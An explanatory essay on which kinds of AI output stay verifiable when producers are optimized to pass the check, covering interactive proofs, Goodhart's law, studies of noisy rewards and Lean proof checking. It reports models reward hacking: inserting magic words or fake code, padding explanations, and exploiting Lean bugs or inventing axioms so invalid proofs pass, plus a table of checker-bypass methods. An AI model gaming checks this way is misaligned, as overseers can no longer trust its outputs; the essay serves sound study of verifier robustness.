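# Which Domains Stay Verifiable When AI Outputs Are Optimized to Pass the Check

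## Two ways to grade a checker

AI systems now produce far more mathematical proofs, computer programs, numerical answers, forecasts and long pieces of advice than people can examine line by line, so developers and users need checks to sort the good from the bad. A program may verify each step of a proof, a set of tests may check software, an answer key may check a sum, and a human reader or another AI system may judge an essay. Developers also train AI systems by rewarding the outputs that a check accepts, so the systems learn, among other things, how to pass. A check that sorts ordinary work well can do much worse on work that a person or a training process has shaped to pass it.

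The *producer* is the person or AI system whose output is being checked. The *checker* is whatever accepts or rejects that output. It can be a program, a test suite, an answer key, an event in the world, a person or a model.

### Strangers and forgeries

A phone that unlocks when its owner looks at it is a checker. The person who shows a face to the camera is the producer, and the face is the output. The phone can fail by unlocking for a face that is not the owner's, which is a *false acceptance* (called a "false positive" in many fields), or by staying locked for the owner, which is a *false rejection* ("false negative").

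Google sorts the face and fingerprint locks on Android phones into three security classes, and Android's *Measure biometric unlock security* gives the limits for each. In ordinary use, all three classes allow a lock to open for up to one randomly chosen stranger in 50,000 and to refuse its owner up to one time in ten. The classes differ in the security of the surrounding hardware and software, and in how often a lock may open for a deliberate fake, such as a printed photograph, a video on a screen or a 3D-printed mask. The best class allows up to 7%, the middle one up to 20% and the lowest up to 30%. So a lock in the best class may open for a good fake 3,500 times as often as for a stranger, and you couldn't tell this from the figure for strangers.

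The testers also search for the most effective way to present each fake. They fold the photograph at the cheeks to suggest depth, change the lighting and tilt it in steps of ten degrees until they find the position that unlocks the phone most reliably. They start counting only after that, because they want to measure the system at its weakest point. When Google introduced the separate measure for fakes, the Android Developers Blog (2018) explained that the older rates describe random inputs and leave out any active attacker, so they are of little use for judging resistance to one.

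The same split runs through every kind of checking. *Average accuracy* is the share of correct verdicts a checker gives on outputs made without regard to the checker. If a share $w$ of those outputs is wrong, and the checker wrongly accepts a fraction $f$ of the wrong ones and wrongly rejects a fraction $r$ of the correct ones, then

$$\text{average accuracy} = 1 - (1-w)\,r - w\,f.$$

The figure depends on the mix. Where 95% of the outputs are correct, a rubber stamp that accepts everything is 95% accurate.

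*Completeness* means that a checker accepts correct outputs. *Adversarial soundness* means that it rejects wrong outputs even when the producer searches for one that will pass. Having both is difficult, but either is trivial to get alone, since accepting everything guarantees completeness and rejecting everything guarantees soundness.

How much soundness matters depends on the *optimization pressure*, meaning how hard a producer is selected or trained for acceptance. This pressure can come from drawing many samples and keeping whichever passes, from directed search, or from reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own successes at passing. It also matters whether the checker's mistakes are random or persistent. A tired examiner who misreads one script in fifty at random will probably get the same script right on a second reading. A *persistent error* is a mistake the checker repeats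 every time it sees the same output, as when a phone always unlocks for one particular folded photograph. A search can find persistent errors and keep exploiting them. Gaining the checker's approval this way, without doing the task the approval stands for, is usually called *reward hacking*.

### Where soundness comes from

The strict notion of soundness comes from theoretical computer science. *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1989), which first circulated in 1985, started from three demands on a procedure for proving theorems. It should be possible to prove a true theorem and impossible to prove a false one, and checking the proof should be quick no matter how long it took to find.

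In their setting, a prover with unlimited computing power exchanges messages with a verifier that must finish in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the statement's length). The verifier may toss coins and hide the results from the prover. This is an interactive proof if the verifier almost always accepts a true statement from an honest prover and almost never accepts a false statement from *any* prover, including one built only to cheat.

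Their opening example shows how this can work. Call a number a square modulo 7 if it is the remainder of some $z^2$ on division by 7. The squares are then 1, 2 and 4, and the non-squares 3, 5 and 6. Suppose the prover claims that $y$ is not a square. The verifier picks a random $z$, secretly tosses a coin, and sends the remainder of $z^2$ for heads or of $z^2y$ for tails. The prover must answer whether the number it received is a square. If the claim is true, heads always yields a square and tails never does: with $y=3$ and $z=2$, the verifier sends either 4 or 5. A prover that can tell squares from non-squares recovers the coin every time. If the claim is false, say $y=2$, then both heads and tails yield squares, and they yield each square equally often. Nothing in the message depends on the coin, and the most powerful prover imaginable can only guess. It survives $n$ rounds with probability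 $2^{-n}$, which for twenty rounds is less than one in a million. (With a modulus as small as 7 the verifier could simply work out the answer alone. The protocol earns its keep with very large numbers, where nobody knows a fast way to do that.)

The small chance of error here comes from the verifier's own coin flips, not from averaging over typical statements or well-behaved provers, so a prover gains nothing by being atypical. As Goldwasser and colleagues remark, the verifier does not need to trust the prover or even know its program. Repeating the exchange with fresh coin flips can make the chance of error as small as desired, but repetition cannot do this for a persistent error.

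Weaker versions of the guarantee differ in which cheats they cover. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), which applies interactive proofs to AI safety, separates statistical soundness, which holds against provers of unlimited power, from computational soundness, which holds only against provers that run in polynomial time. The guarantee is weaker still when the checker is itself a trained model. *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) aims only for a low rate of false acceptance on wrong solutions found with a limited amount of optimization. A claim that a checker is sound is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which provers it covers and how much searching they have done.

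### Right on average, or right this time

*Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to machine learning. In its example, a student named Bob asks a language model an algebra question and gets the answer 42. Bob knows that the model scores 90% on algebra benchmarks, but that score measures accuracy across many questions and doesn't guarantee that this answer is correct.

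In their notation $F^*(x)$ is the correct answer to question $x$, and $\mu$ is the distribution from which questions come. A model is $\alpha$-correct if

$$\Pr_{x\sim\mu}\,[\,y = F^*(x)\,] \ge \alpha,$$

where $y$ is the model's answer. A verifier $V$ has soundness error $s$ if, for *every* question $x$, *every* wrong answer $y$ and *every* prover $P$,

$$\Pr\,[\,V \text{ accepts } y \text{ after questioning } P\,] \le s.$$

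Only the first line contains a distribution. A model is "self-proving" to degree $\beta$ if, on questions drawn from $\mu$, it gives an answer and gets $V$ to accept it with probability at least $\beta$. At least a share $\beta - s$ of its answers are therefore correct, and we can know this without an answer key.

They tried this on a small task, finding the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers up to 10,000. The proof that accompanies an answer is a pair of integers known as Bézout coefficients. For example, the greatest common divisor of 30 and 42 is 6. The proof works because 6 divides both numbers and $3\times30 - 2\times42 = 6$. Any common divisor of 30 and 42 must also divide the left-hand side, so it cannot exceed 6. A wrong answer fails one of these two checks. The number 3 divides both 30 and 42, but every sum of their multiples is a multiple of 6, so no coefficients produce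 3. The number 12 is easy to produce ($42-30$) but does not divide 30. Because no wrong answer has a passing proof, a producer cannot find one however long it searches, and the soundness error is exactly zero.

The experiment used a transformer with 6.3 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Trained in the ordinary way, it gave the correct divisor for 99.8% of pairs but proved none of its answers. After training on examples of accepted proofs, it proved 60.3% of them. Reinforcement learning with the verifier's verdict as the reward then raised that to 78.3%. A model also trained on intermediate steps of the calculation proved 96.0% of its answers, and 98.6% of its answers were correct.

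The first model has the best average accuracy, but its user cannot tell which two answers in a thousand are wrong. The last model gives a proof with 96 answers in a hundred, so its user can rely on every one of those and knows which four to doubt. Most of those four are correct, but the model failed to prove them. For an output that really matters, I suspect most people would choose the last model. *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs* (NeurIPS 2025) explains the guarantee they would get.

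Someone must write a verifier for each task and prove it sound, which requires a mathematical definition of the correct answer. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) test how far this requirement can be loosened by letting a fallible person do the checking. Their example is a conference organizer who wants to know whether an AI-written schedule is free of conflicts. If the schedule must meet $J$ requirements and the organizer checks one at random, a faulty schedule fails with probability at least $1/J$, whatever the AI system says in its defence. More checks catch more faults, but each also gives the organizer another chance to make a mistake and reject a good schedule. Someone who performs each check correctly 99% of the time has only about a 37% chance of completing 100 checks without a mistake. The paper's guarantee holds against every strategy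 the producer could use, provided the application supplies a bound on how often a single check passes a false claim. Choosing the requirement at random supplies that bound for a schedule, but it is hard to see what would supply one for an essay on economic policy.

### Five kinds of output

Formal proofs are arguments written in a programming-like language such as Lean. A small program inside the proof assistant, the *kernel*, checks every step, usually within seconds or minutes. The kernel is part of the *trusted base*, everything that must work correctly for an acceptance to be trustworthy. The kernel checks the proof against a *specification*, a formal statement that may not match what somebody wanted.

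Code comes with tests, which run the program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Running them takes seconds for a small program and sometimes hours for a large one.

Checking short and numerical answers, such as the result of a competition problem, takes only a quick computation or a comparison with a key, which is almost instant once the key exists.

People make predictions, often as probabilities, about an event that may be a day or several decades away. After the event, someone decides how the question turned out, a step forecasters call *resolution*, and a formula scores the prediction against the outcome.

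A person or a model judges essays, advice and written arguments. A person takes minutes or hours to judge each one, and a model takes seconds. Thoroughly checking every factual claim can take longer than the writing did.

### The usual ranking

Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025) clearly states the common view of which outputs are easy to check. Wei, an AI researcher, observes that many tasks, such as sudoku, are far easier to check than to do, while a few are harder to check than to do. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a sentence, but it would take years to find out whether it is good for people. His "verifier's law" holds that the more verifiable a task is, the easier it is to train an AI system to do it. By verifiable he means that everyone agrees what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the verdict tracks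 quality closely ("low noise"), and solutions can be ranked by how good they are.

Applying these to the five domains ranks them in much the same order as average accuracy would. Proofs, code with good tests and short answers with a key do well on nearly everything. Predictions come next. Events eventually settle them, but slowly, and a single outcome is a noisy test of a probability. Essays and advice come last because readers disagree about what a good one is.

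People often treat the items at the top of this list as one class. In *Verifiability* (2025), Andrej Karpathy groups mathematics and code among the tasks where AI advances fastest, and contrasts them with creative and strategic work. In *LLM verification* (2025), the economist Tom Cunningham describes proofs checked in Lean and code checked by unit tests as one pattern. He predicts that it will spread to all other knowledge work, with AI models certifying that a document is accurate and consistent.

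As an account of what is easy to train, this seems right to me. It is much less use as an account of what is safe to accept. Karpathy's own list of verifiable things includes the amount of time people spend watching videos, which is easy to measure and easy to optimize and has nothing to do with being correct. Wei's low noise is a correlation, and a correlation is an average over some collection of outputs. None of his five properties concerns whether wrong outputs that pass exist, or how long a search would take to find one. (He does ask that tests have "ample coverage", which is a step in that direction.)

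The single class also hides differences between checkers. A kernel checks every step of a proof, while a test suite runs a program on only some inputs. An answer key checks only the final answer. In *rethinking verifiability*, Kim also distinguishes coding tasks that come with their own tests from competition problems that can be checked only against the true answer. Such a key doesn't help with a *superhuman output*, one that no available person could have produced or can fully follow.

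If Wei's law is true, the problem is more pressing. Training works best where checking is easy, so AI systems will be optimized hardest against the checkers at the top of the ranking, over millions of attempts. The ranking was drawn up for outputs made without regard to the checker, and it may not hold for outputs selected to pass.

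## Why a checker that is 99% accurate can fail under selection

Whether an accepted output is correct depends on the producer as well as on the checker. Suppose a producer gets a task right with probability $p$ on each attempt, and the checker accepts a correct output with probability $c$ and a wrong one with probability $f$. Out of $N$ attempts, about $Npc$ are both correct and accepted, and about $N(1-p)f$ are wrong and accepted anyway. The share of accepted outputs that are correct is therefore

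$$\frac{pc}{pc+(1-p)f}.$$

Take a checker that accepts every correct output ($c=1$) and one wrong output in a hundred ($f=0.01$).

| Producer's success rate | Checker's average accuracy | Share of accepted outputs that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.5% | 99.0% |
| 10% | 99.1% | 91.7% |
| 1% | 99.0% | 50.3% |
| 0.1% | 99.0% | 9.1% |

The checker's accuracy barely changes from row to row, but its approval becomes much weaker evidence that an output is correct. An acceptance multiplies the odds that an output is correct by $c/f$, which is 100 here. If a producer is right half the time, the odds start even and end at 100 to 1. If it is right once in a hundred attempts, they start at 1 to 99 and end roughly even. Doctors face the same problem when they screen for a rare disease, where most positive results can be false even if the test is good. Success rates are lowest on the hardest tasks,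 which are often the ones where a user most needs the check.

The value of $f$ also depends on the producer. A stronger producer makes fewer mistakes, but the ones it still makes can be harder to catch. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) warns that stronger models produce wrong outputs that pass a fixed check more often, and advises measuring the error rates again whenever the producer changes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites an AI checker without an answer key whose rejection rate for wrong outputs fell from 68% to 17% as the producer grew stronger. So $f$ rose from 0.32 to 0.83, and an acceptance could then multiply the odds that an output was correct by at most 1.2, down from 3.1.

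### More attempts

Now suppose the producer cannot do the task but can make unlimited attempts. The chance that the checker accepts at least one of $n$ independent wrong attempts is $1-0.99^n$, which is about 63% for 100 attempts and 99% for 500.

If the producer can sometimes do the task, allowing more attempts makes it more likely that some output passes, but not that the first passing output is correct. Each attempt is independent and has the same odds, so the formula above still gives the probability that this output is correct, whatever the limit on attempts.

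When tasks vary in difficulty, extra attempts can lower the share of accepted outputs that are correct. In one hypothetical set of 100 tasks, the producer solves 50 on half its attempts and can never solve the other 50. With one attempt at each task, the checker accepts about 26 outputs, and 97% of them are correct. With up to 500 attempts at each, it accepts an output for nearly every task, but only half of those outputs are correct. The checker accepts outputs for the solvable tasks within a few attempts, so most of the extra attempts go to the impossible tasks, where any accepted output is wrong.

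*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) makes the same distinction between perfect and imperfect checkers. A user can keep drawing samples until one passes and then trust it if the checker never accepts a wrong output, but otherwise more computing power does not help the user tell which accepted outputs are correct.

### Asking again

A second check helps if the checker errs at random. A wrong output that passed once has a 1% chance of passing again, so requiring two acceptances cuts the rate of false acceptance to one in 10,000. The chance that at least one of 500 wrong outputs passes falls from 99% to about 5%. Requiring three acceptances lowers that chance to 0.05%.

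But if the same 1% consists of persistent errors, the checker always accepts one wrong output in a hundred and always rejects the other 99, so requiring more acceptances doesn't catch any more errors.

Consulting other checkers helps only to the extent that their mistakes differ. Suppose each member of a panel has a 60% chance of accepting a particular wrong output. A majority of three then accepts it with probability 65%, a majority of five with probability 68%, and a large enough panel almost certainly accepts it. Adding AI judges can therefore make a false acceptance more likely, as *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* warns can happen when the judges share blind spots.

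### Searching for what passes

The rate $f$ is an average over the wrong outputs that a producer ordinarily makes. If $q(y)$ is the probability that a wrong output is $y$, then $f$ is the sum of $q(y)$ over all the wrong outputs that pass. A wrong output with a probability of one in a billion adds almost nothing to this sum, and a developer who tests the checker on a million ordinary outputs will probably never see it. But a producer that searches for outputs that pass can change $q$ by concentrating all its attempts on that one output, and the measured $f$ then no longer predicts how often it will succeed. The checker's reliability under selection depends instead on whether any wrong output passes and how much work it takes to find one. No wrong output passes the greatest-common-divisor check in the previous section.

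Drawing $n$ samples and keeping the one with the highest score is a mild form of search. It cannot make any output more than $n$ times as likely as before, so even with 500 samples a one-in-a-billion output stays below one in a million. Researchers measure the overall shift with the KL divergence, which is the average, over the selected outputs, of the logarithm of the ratio between an output's new probability and its old one. They long treated its value for best-of-$n$ selection as exactly

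$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n},$$

or 3.6 for 100 samples and 5.2 for 500. Later work showed that this is only an upper bound, and *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) lists it as one. A pass-or-fail check shows why. If half of all outputs pass and the user picks at random among those that do, selection can at most double an output's probability. The divergence then never exceeds $\log 2$, about 0.7, however many samples the user draws. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proposes a closer estimate for such cases.

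Reinforcement learning has no such ceiling unless the developer imposes one. Each rewarded output makes similar outputs more likely in the next round, where they earn more reward, so a rare trick can become the model's normal behaviour.

### Four ways for a measure to fail

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being reliable once people use it as a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms by which this happens.

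The *regressional* variant needs only an imprecise score. Suppose a score is the sum of true quality and a random error, both normally distributed with the same spread. An output that scores four points above average then has an expected quality only two points above average, because selecting for high scores also selects for lucky errors. Selection still improves quality, but by less than it raises scores. *Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests that this is the easiest variant to handle, because anyone who knows the size of the error can discount the score to match.

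In the *extremal* variant, selection pushes outputs beyond the range where anyone had observed the score to correlate with quality. For example, a wind gauge may be accurate in ordinary weather but read too low in a storm that exceeds its design limits. *Embedded Agency* points out that the correlation can break down abruptly and with little warning.

The *causal* variant arises when someone changes the score, or something that feeds into it, without improving quality to match. A teacher can raise marks by altering them. Drilling pupils in exam technique is less blatant, but it also weakens the link between marks and knowledge.

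The *adversarial* variant involves someone else with different aims. In a story that may not be true, British authorities in colonial India offered a bounty for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it.

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the "adversarial" category is too broad to be very useful and that, unlike the other variants, it is defined by agents rather than statistics. This matters for AI training because a model can learn to exploit a check, much as people bred cobras to collect a bounty, without intending to cheat anyone, since training reinforces whatever passed.

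How much harm selection does depends on the size of the checker's largest errors. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which optimizing the measure further stops helping, from a strong form, in which it does damage. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that which form applies depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between measure and goal. If very large gaps are common enough, the highest scores go mostly to outputs where the measure is badly wrong.

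### When noisy rewards are good enough

Several studies have found that AI systems can learn from very unreliable checkers. If the errors are random, a correct output receives a reward of 1 with probability $c$, and a wrong one does with probability $f$. The average difference in reward is $c-f$, so as long as $c$ is greater than $f$, random errors weaken the training signal but do not reverse it.

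Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained a model on programming tasks while corrupting the test results. With 5% false acceptances and 5% false rejections, the model's best average test score was 0.892. With 30% of each it was 0.869, and with 50% of each it was 0.781. At 50% the verdict carries no information about correctness, so something else must have contributed to that score. Most of these figures come from a single run. Gupta and Joshi cite another study in which a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, rose from 5% to 72% on a mathematics benchmark even though the reward was reversed on 40% of the questions. With clean rewards it reached 76%. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the rewards were reversed.

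Developers can also correct for random errors when they know the rates. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, replace the observed reward $\tilde R$ with

$$\hat R = \frac{\tilde R - f}{c-f}.$$

With $c=0.9$ and $f=0.2$, an accepted output gets a reward of 1.14 and a rejected one gets −0.29. The average reward is then exactly 1 for correct outputs and 0 for wrong ones. A second method needs only the rate of false rejections, which a small AI model can help estimate during training by rechecking some of the rejected outputs.

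Both corrections assume that the checker's error rates do not depend on what an output contains. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that real checkers break this assumption, and report that their methods still worked when they broke it on purpose. But Gupta and Joshi found no test of either method against a false acceptance that the model could learn to trigger.

Random errors that don't prevent training from working may still make a checker too unreliable for a user. A checker that reverses 40% of its verdicts at random has $c=0.6$ and $f=0.4$, so each acceptance multiplies the odds of correctness by only 1.5. Training can use this weak signal because it averages over thousands of verdicts, but someone deciding whether to rely on one output usually has only one verdict.

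### When the model can learn the error

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) built persistent errors into an otherwise perfect checker. They trained models to add and subtract decimal numbers, and training with the error-free checker raised the success rate from about 20% to 90%. Moderate random errors only slowed this improvement, as did persistent false rejections, which the models learned to avoid. When the checker rejected correct answers written in English, one model switched to Chinese. Another learned to insert repetitive English words, which confused the program that identified the language.

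Persistent false acceptances did lasting harm. When the checker accepted answers that were merely close, the false acceptance rate rose to nearly 100% within about 50 training steps and progress stalled. When it accepted any output containing the word "Certainly", the model began mostly sound reasoning with that word, and its performance also stalled below the level it reached without the false acceptances. When the accepted word was "python", the model wrote fake code followed by an invented result, and its true success rate fell almost to zero.

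The initial error rate did not predict these outcomes. In one comparison, the researchers let the checker accept near misses on only one side of the correct answer instead of both. This halved the range of wrong answers that passed, but training went worse, apparently because the model learned to guess consistently on that side. For phrases, the outcome depended on how often the model already used the phrase and whether it tended to appear in good or bad work. Among phrases that tended to appear in bad work, common ones led to collapse, while rare ones died out before the model could exploit them.

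Using a perfect checker on every tenth step rescued most of the stalled runs, but preventing a collapse required using it on every second step. Even then, the model usually learned to include the magic word as well as get the sum right.

### An experiment with an exact oracle

A researcher who trains a model against a faulty checker usually has no perfect one to compare it with. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi et al., 2026) uses a task where the outputs are written explanations and a perfect checker exists. The models explain the decisions of a gate, a set of rules that allows or blocks actions by AI agents. Each decision depends on ten features, such as the user's role, the strength of their login and any past violations. These features have only 124,416 possible combinations, so a program called the oracle can work through them all and find every minimal set of features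 that settles a decision.

An explanation has a high true reward if it cites the features that settled the decision and leaves out irrelevant ones. The reward combines precision (the share of cited features that matter) with recall (the share of one minimal set of deciding features that the explanation cites), and subtracts penalties for excessive length or for misstating the decision.

The researchers then made seven kinds of faulty checker. They measured each checker's *selection error*, the chance that it gives the higher score to the worse of two explanations, counting ties as half. They also noted whether its scores were too generous or too strict on average. They then trained a four-billion-parameter model against each checker for 150 steps, while the oracle scored every output in the background. The model began with a true reward of 0.731. Where the table gives two final rewards for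 one checker, they come from two runs.

| Checker | Selection error | Average bias | Final true reward | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact oracle | 0 | none | 0.838 and 0.905 | improved |
| Sufficiency: do the cited features settle the decision? | 0.209 | generous | 0.667 and 0.639 | hacked |
| Recall only: no penalty for irrelevant features | 0.193 | generous | 0.692 | hacked |
| Outcome only: is the stated decision right? | 0.453 | generous | 0.714 | starved |
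| Random errors on 5% of features | 0.080 | strict | 0.821 | diluted |
| Random errors on 15% | 0.192 | strict | 0.678 and 0.648 | diluted |
| Random errors on 30% | 0.351 | strict | 0.641 | diluted |
| Outdated copy of the gate, one rule missing | 0.066 | strict | 0.875 and 0.840 | harmless |
| Related features treated as one | 0.036 | generous | 0.844 and 0.806 | mostly harmless |
| AI model identifies the cited features | 0.090 | strict | 0.865 | harmless |

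The sufficiency checker gives the clearest case of reward hacking. It tests only whether the cited features are enough to determine the decision, so adding irrelevant ones does not lower the score. In one run, the checker's score ended at 0.940 while the true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Late in training, the model cited eight features when three would have been enough. Its explanations did not grow longer, so counting words would not have revealed the padding.

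The outcome-only checker failed differently. Almost every explanation stated the right decision and got full marks, so the model could learn nothing from 137 of the 150 steps. Random errors did not stop learning in this way, but they made the signal less useful. The harmless checkers often gave an explanation the wrong score, but they usually ranked the better of two explanations higher. Training depends on that ranking because it compares outputs with one another.

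In these runs, damage was roughly proportional to selection error times the share of steps that taught the model anything. For the same value of that product, generous checkers did about 2.3 times as much damage as strict ones. Generosity alone doesn't cause hacking, though. The checker that merged related features was also slightly generous, but it did little harm because it rarely misranked anything.

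The size of the damage did not replicate. With the original software, training on the sufficiency checker lowered true reward by 0.218 compared with training on the oracle. The researchers then rewrote the training program and ran ten more comparisons, using two models and several technical settings. The checker lowered true reward in all ten, and the reduction was more than two standard errors from zero in seven, but it ranged only from 0.017 to 0.096. They ruled out three technical explanations for the difference, and its cause remains unknown. Generous checkers again did more damage per unit than strict ones, though the estimated ratio of 3.2 had an interval from 1.0 to 10.5.

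The AI checker's good result comes from a single run, and it only had to identify which features a text mentions, a much narrower task than judging whether an essay is sound. Arunkumar and colleagues also assume that checkers in mathematics and code are exact, but some test suites accept faulty programs.

Their results fit Gupta and Joshi's account of why studies of noisy rewards seem to disagree. Studies that report noisy rewards as tolerable mostly flip verdicts at random, and a model cannot learn to trigger random errors. The worst failures come from false acceptances that a model can find and reproduce.

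### Five questions for any checker

Average accuracy leaves out most of what decides these cases. For each kind of output, five questions matter more.

1. *How many wrong outputs pass?* Sometimes a mathematical proof shows that the number is zero. Otherwise, tests on ordinary outputs give only an average, and finding no false acceptances in a sample does not show that there are none.

2. *How hard are they to find?* This depends on the producer. When Arunkumar and colleagues trained a small model called Phi-3.5-mini against the sufficiency checker, they found no clear damage. After they gave the same model more preliminary training, the damage became clear. A loophole can be out of reach for one model and easy for a more capable one.

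3. *Does the error persist?* If it does, somebody has to change the checker or add one that fails on different outputs.

4. *Can people find the error afterwards and repair it?* They need some other evidence that the output was wrong, and they need it while they can still withdraw the output or undo what followed from it.

5. *How much does one failure contaminate?* A wrong answer to an isolated question may do little harm, whereas a false result that others build on can spoil all their work. Rewarding a trick during training can also spread it to new tasks. When Arunkumar and colleagues tested their padding model on five real access policies that it had never seen, it still cited nearly every feature. Its overall score was the highest of any model they tested, because on those policies the scoring formula happened to favour citing everything.

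## Formal proofs: can the proof checker itself be fooled?

Much recent AI work on formal proofs uses the proof assistant Lean, which Microsoft began developing in the early 2010s to verify software. Older proof assistants include Rocq (formerly Coq), Isabelle and HOL Light. These systems are designed to meet the same standard as the greatest-common-divisor check, which no wrong answer can pass. If the underlying logic is consistent, no false statement has a valid formal proof. But the checker is itself software and can have bugs.

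### How Lean checks a proof

In Lean, a statement is a type and a proof is a value of that type, much as 7 is a value of the type "natural number". A proof of "P and Q" is a pair containing a proof of P and a proof of Q. A proof that "P and Q" implies "Q and P" is a function that takes such a pair and returns it in the opposite order. The computer checks this proof by confirming that the function returns a proof of Q followed by a proof of P. Logicians call an expression that represents a proof, such as this function, a *proof term*.

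Proof terms can be enormous, so hardly anyone writes them directly. People and AI systems mostly write *tactics*, which are commands that build the proof term by simplifying an expression, splitting a problem into cases or searching a library for a useful theorem. Tactics can be complicated and full of mistakes without making the result unreliable, because the kernel checks the finished term from scratch. ammkrn's *What is the kernel?* describes the kernel as a program with only what is needed to construct and check expressions in Lean's logic.

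This division of labour goes back to Edinburgh LCF, a proof assistant from the 1970s. *50 years of proof assistants* explains that LCF's programming language let users create theorems only by applying rules of inference to axioms or other theorems. Users could program any search procedure, and it still couldn't produce a false theorem as long as the kernel was right. The same reasoning makes Lean attractive for checking AI systems, since its kernel applies the same rules to a proof whoever wrote it.

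The worst failure of a proof checker is to accept a proof of False, which in Lean is a statement that should have no proof. Anyone who can prove False can prove every other statement too. To see why, suppose that A and not-A both have proofs. Since A holds, so does "A or 2 + 2 = 5". But not-A rules out A, which leaves 2 + 2 = 5. The same steps work for any other statement. A bug that makes a proof of False possible is called a *soundness bug*. Someone who knows how to use one can get any statement past the checker, whereas a gap in a test suite lets through only particular faulty programs.

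### Ways round the kernel

It is usually easier to get a false proof approved by bypassing the kernel than by exploiting a flaw in it. A Lean file can add axioms, leave gaps in proofs and run its own code during compilation, all of which have legitimate uses.

Comparator is a checker for proofs whose producer may be cheating. The Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean, maintains it. A user gives it a trusted copy of the statement along with the submitted proof. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes the attacks that a submission might contain and the defences against them.

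| Layer | What a dishonest submission does | What Comparator does |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed axioms | Declares the result, or something that implies it, as an axiom | Allows only Lean's three standard axioms |
| Unfinished steps | Leaves a gap, marked with the placeholder "sorry" | Rejects it, because the placeholder adds an axiom |
| Compiled evaluation | Settles a step by running compiled code that the kernel never examines | Rejects it, because this also adds an axiom |
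| Code run while compiling | Tampers with the verdict | Compiles the file in a sandbox and decides the verdict outside it |
| Swapped statement | Proves a similar theorem, or redefines a term that the theorem uses | Requires the statement and every definition behind it to match the trusted copy |
| Skipped checks | Adds results without sending them to the kernel | Sends the whole submission through the kernel again |
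| The kernel | Exploits a soundness bug | Has no defence of its own |

So users must still trust the kernel, Comparator and the sandbox. They must also supply a statement that means what they intended.

Adamczewski and Bloom needed a checker this strict because they were testing AI systems on open problems, which have no answer key. The 68 problems came from the collection of the mathematician Paul Erdős. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra scored 3% and the four other systems scored zero.

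Lean offers compiled evaluation because its kernel is slow at carrying out calculations inside Lean's logic. The calculation runs as machine code instead, and the user takes the result on trust. In September 2026, the security company Trail of Bits used this feature to write a joke proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic had announced a formal proof of the theorem in 13 million lines. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* presented one small enough for a screenshot, with the ticks that Lean's editor shows beside a correct proof.

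The proof of Fermat's theorem worked because Lean had two definitions of how to cut a piece out of a text, one in its logic and one in compiled code. In one extreme case, the logical definition gave an empty text, while the compiled code returned the whole text. Together they implied that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and any statement, including Fermat's theorem, follows from that contradiction. The company found the mismatch while using GPT-5.6 to review code. The kernel made no mistake, and the extra axiom appeared in the list of axioms that Lean prints on request. Lean's developers merged a fix for the underlying memory problem about three hours after the report and removed the remaining mismatch five days after it.

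Some earlier checkers were easier to fool than Comparator. In January 2026, *SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit* (Hanson, 2026) presented another false proof of Fermat's theorem, which got past two of them, lean4checker and SafeVerify, by giving the kernel a corrupted number. SafeVerify reads Lean's compiled files, which can preserve the corruption. Comparator first writes the proof out as text and reads it back, which removed the corrupted number.

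Henrik Böving, one of the people behind Comparator, replied that it treats every submitted file as malicious. He described everyday Lean as a fast path for well-meaning users and said its weaknesses against hostile users are probably very hard to remove. SafeVerify's developer had a fix within six hours. Hanson thought someone could in principle have used the exploit to claim bounties on a website that pays for proofs. The site was still using play money because its operator was not confident that it was robust.

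### What models found in training

Even a good kernel does not protect a training run whose reward comes from a weaker check in front of it. DeepSeek used reinforcement learning with Lean's feedback to train DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model that writes proofs. In Lean 4.9.0, one tactic could leave a step unproved without producing the usual warning. DeepSeek's researchers reported in 2025 that the model had exploited this, so some of its invalid proofs compiled.

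In *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, Vamshi and Yang (2026) later checked the axioms behind every proof that had compiled. On PutnamBench, a collection of competition problems, some of the model's proofs passed the standard scan for the placeholder "sorry" but still depended on the axiom that "sorry" adds. The audit removed 4 of the model's successes at 32 attempts per problem and 8 at 128 attempts. When a tree search guided the attempts, it removed 11 and 19, respectively. These numbers are consistent with harder selection finding more false acceptances, but Vamshi and Yang do not attribute the difference to the search.

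The kernel was not at fault here either. The list of axioms showed the missing step, but the software that decided whether to accept a proof checked only for problems reported by the compiler and for one word in the text.

*LongCat-Flash-Prover* (Meituan LongCat Team, 2026) lists a wider range of tricks that the team had to guard against when training a 560-billion-parameter model. Some proofs changed the theorem or its conditions, some relied on axioms the model had invented, and others altered the context in which Lean compiled the theorem. The team added what it calls legality detection, which turns the original statement and the finished proof into syntax trees and compares them strictly. With these tricks blocked, the model still solved 97.1% of MiniF2F-Test, a standard set of competition problems, using 72 attempts per problem.

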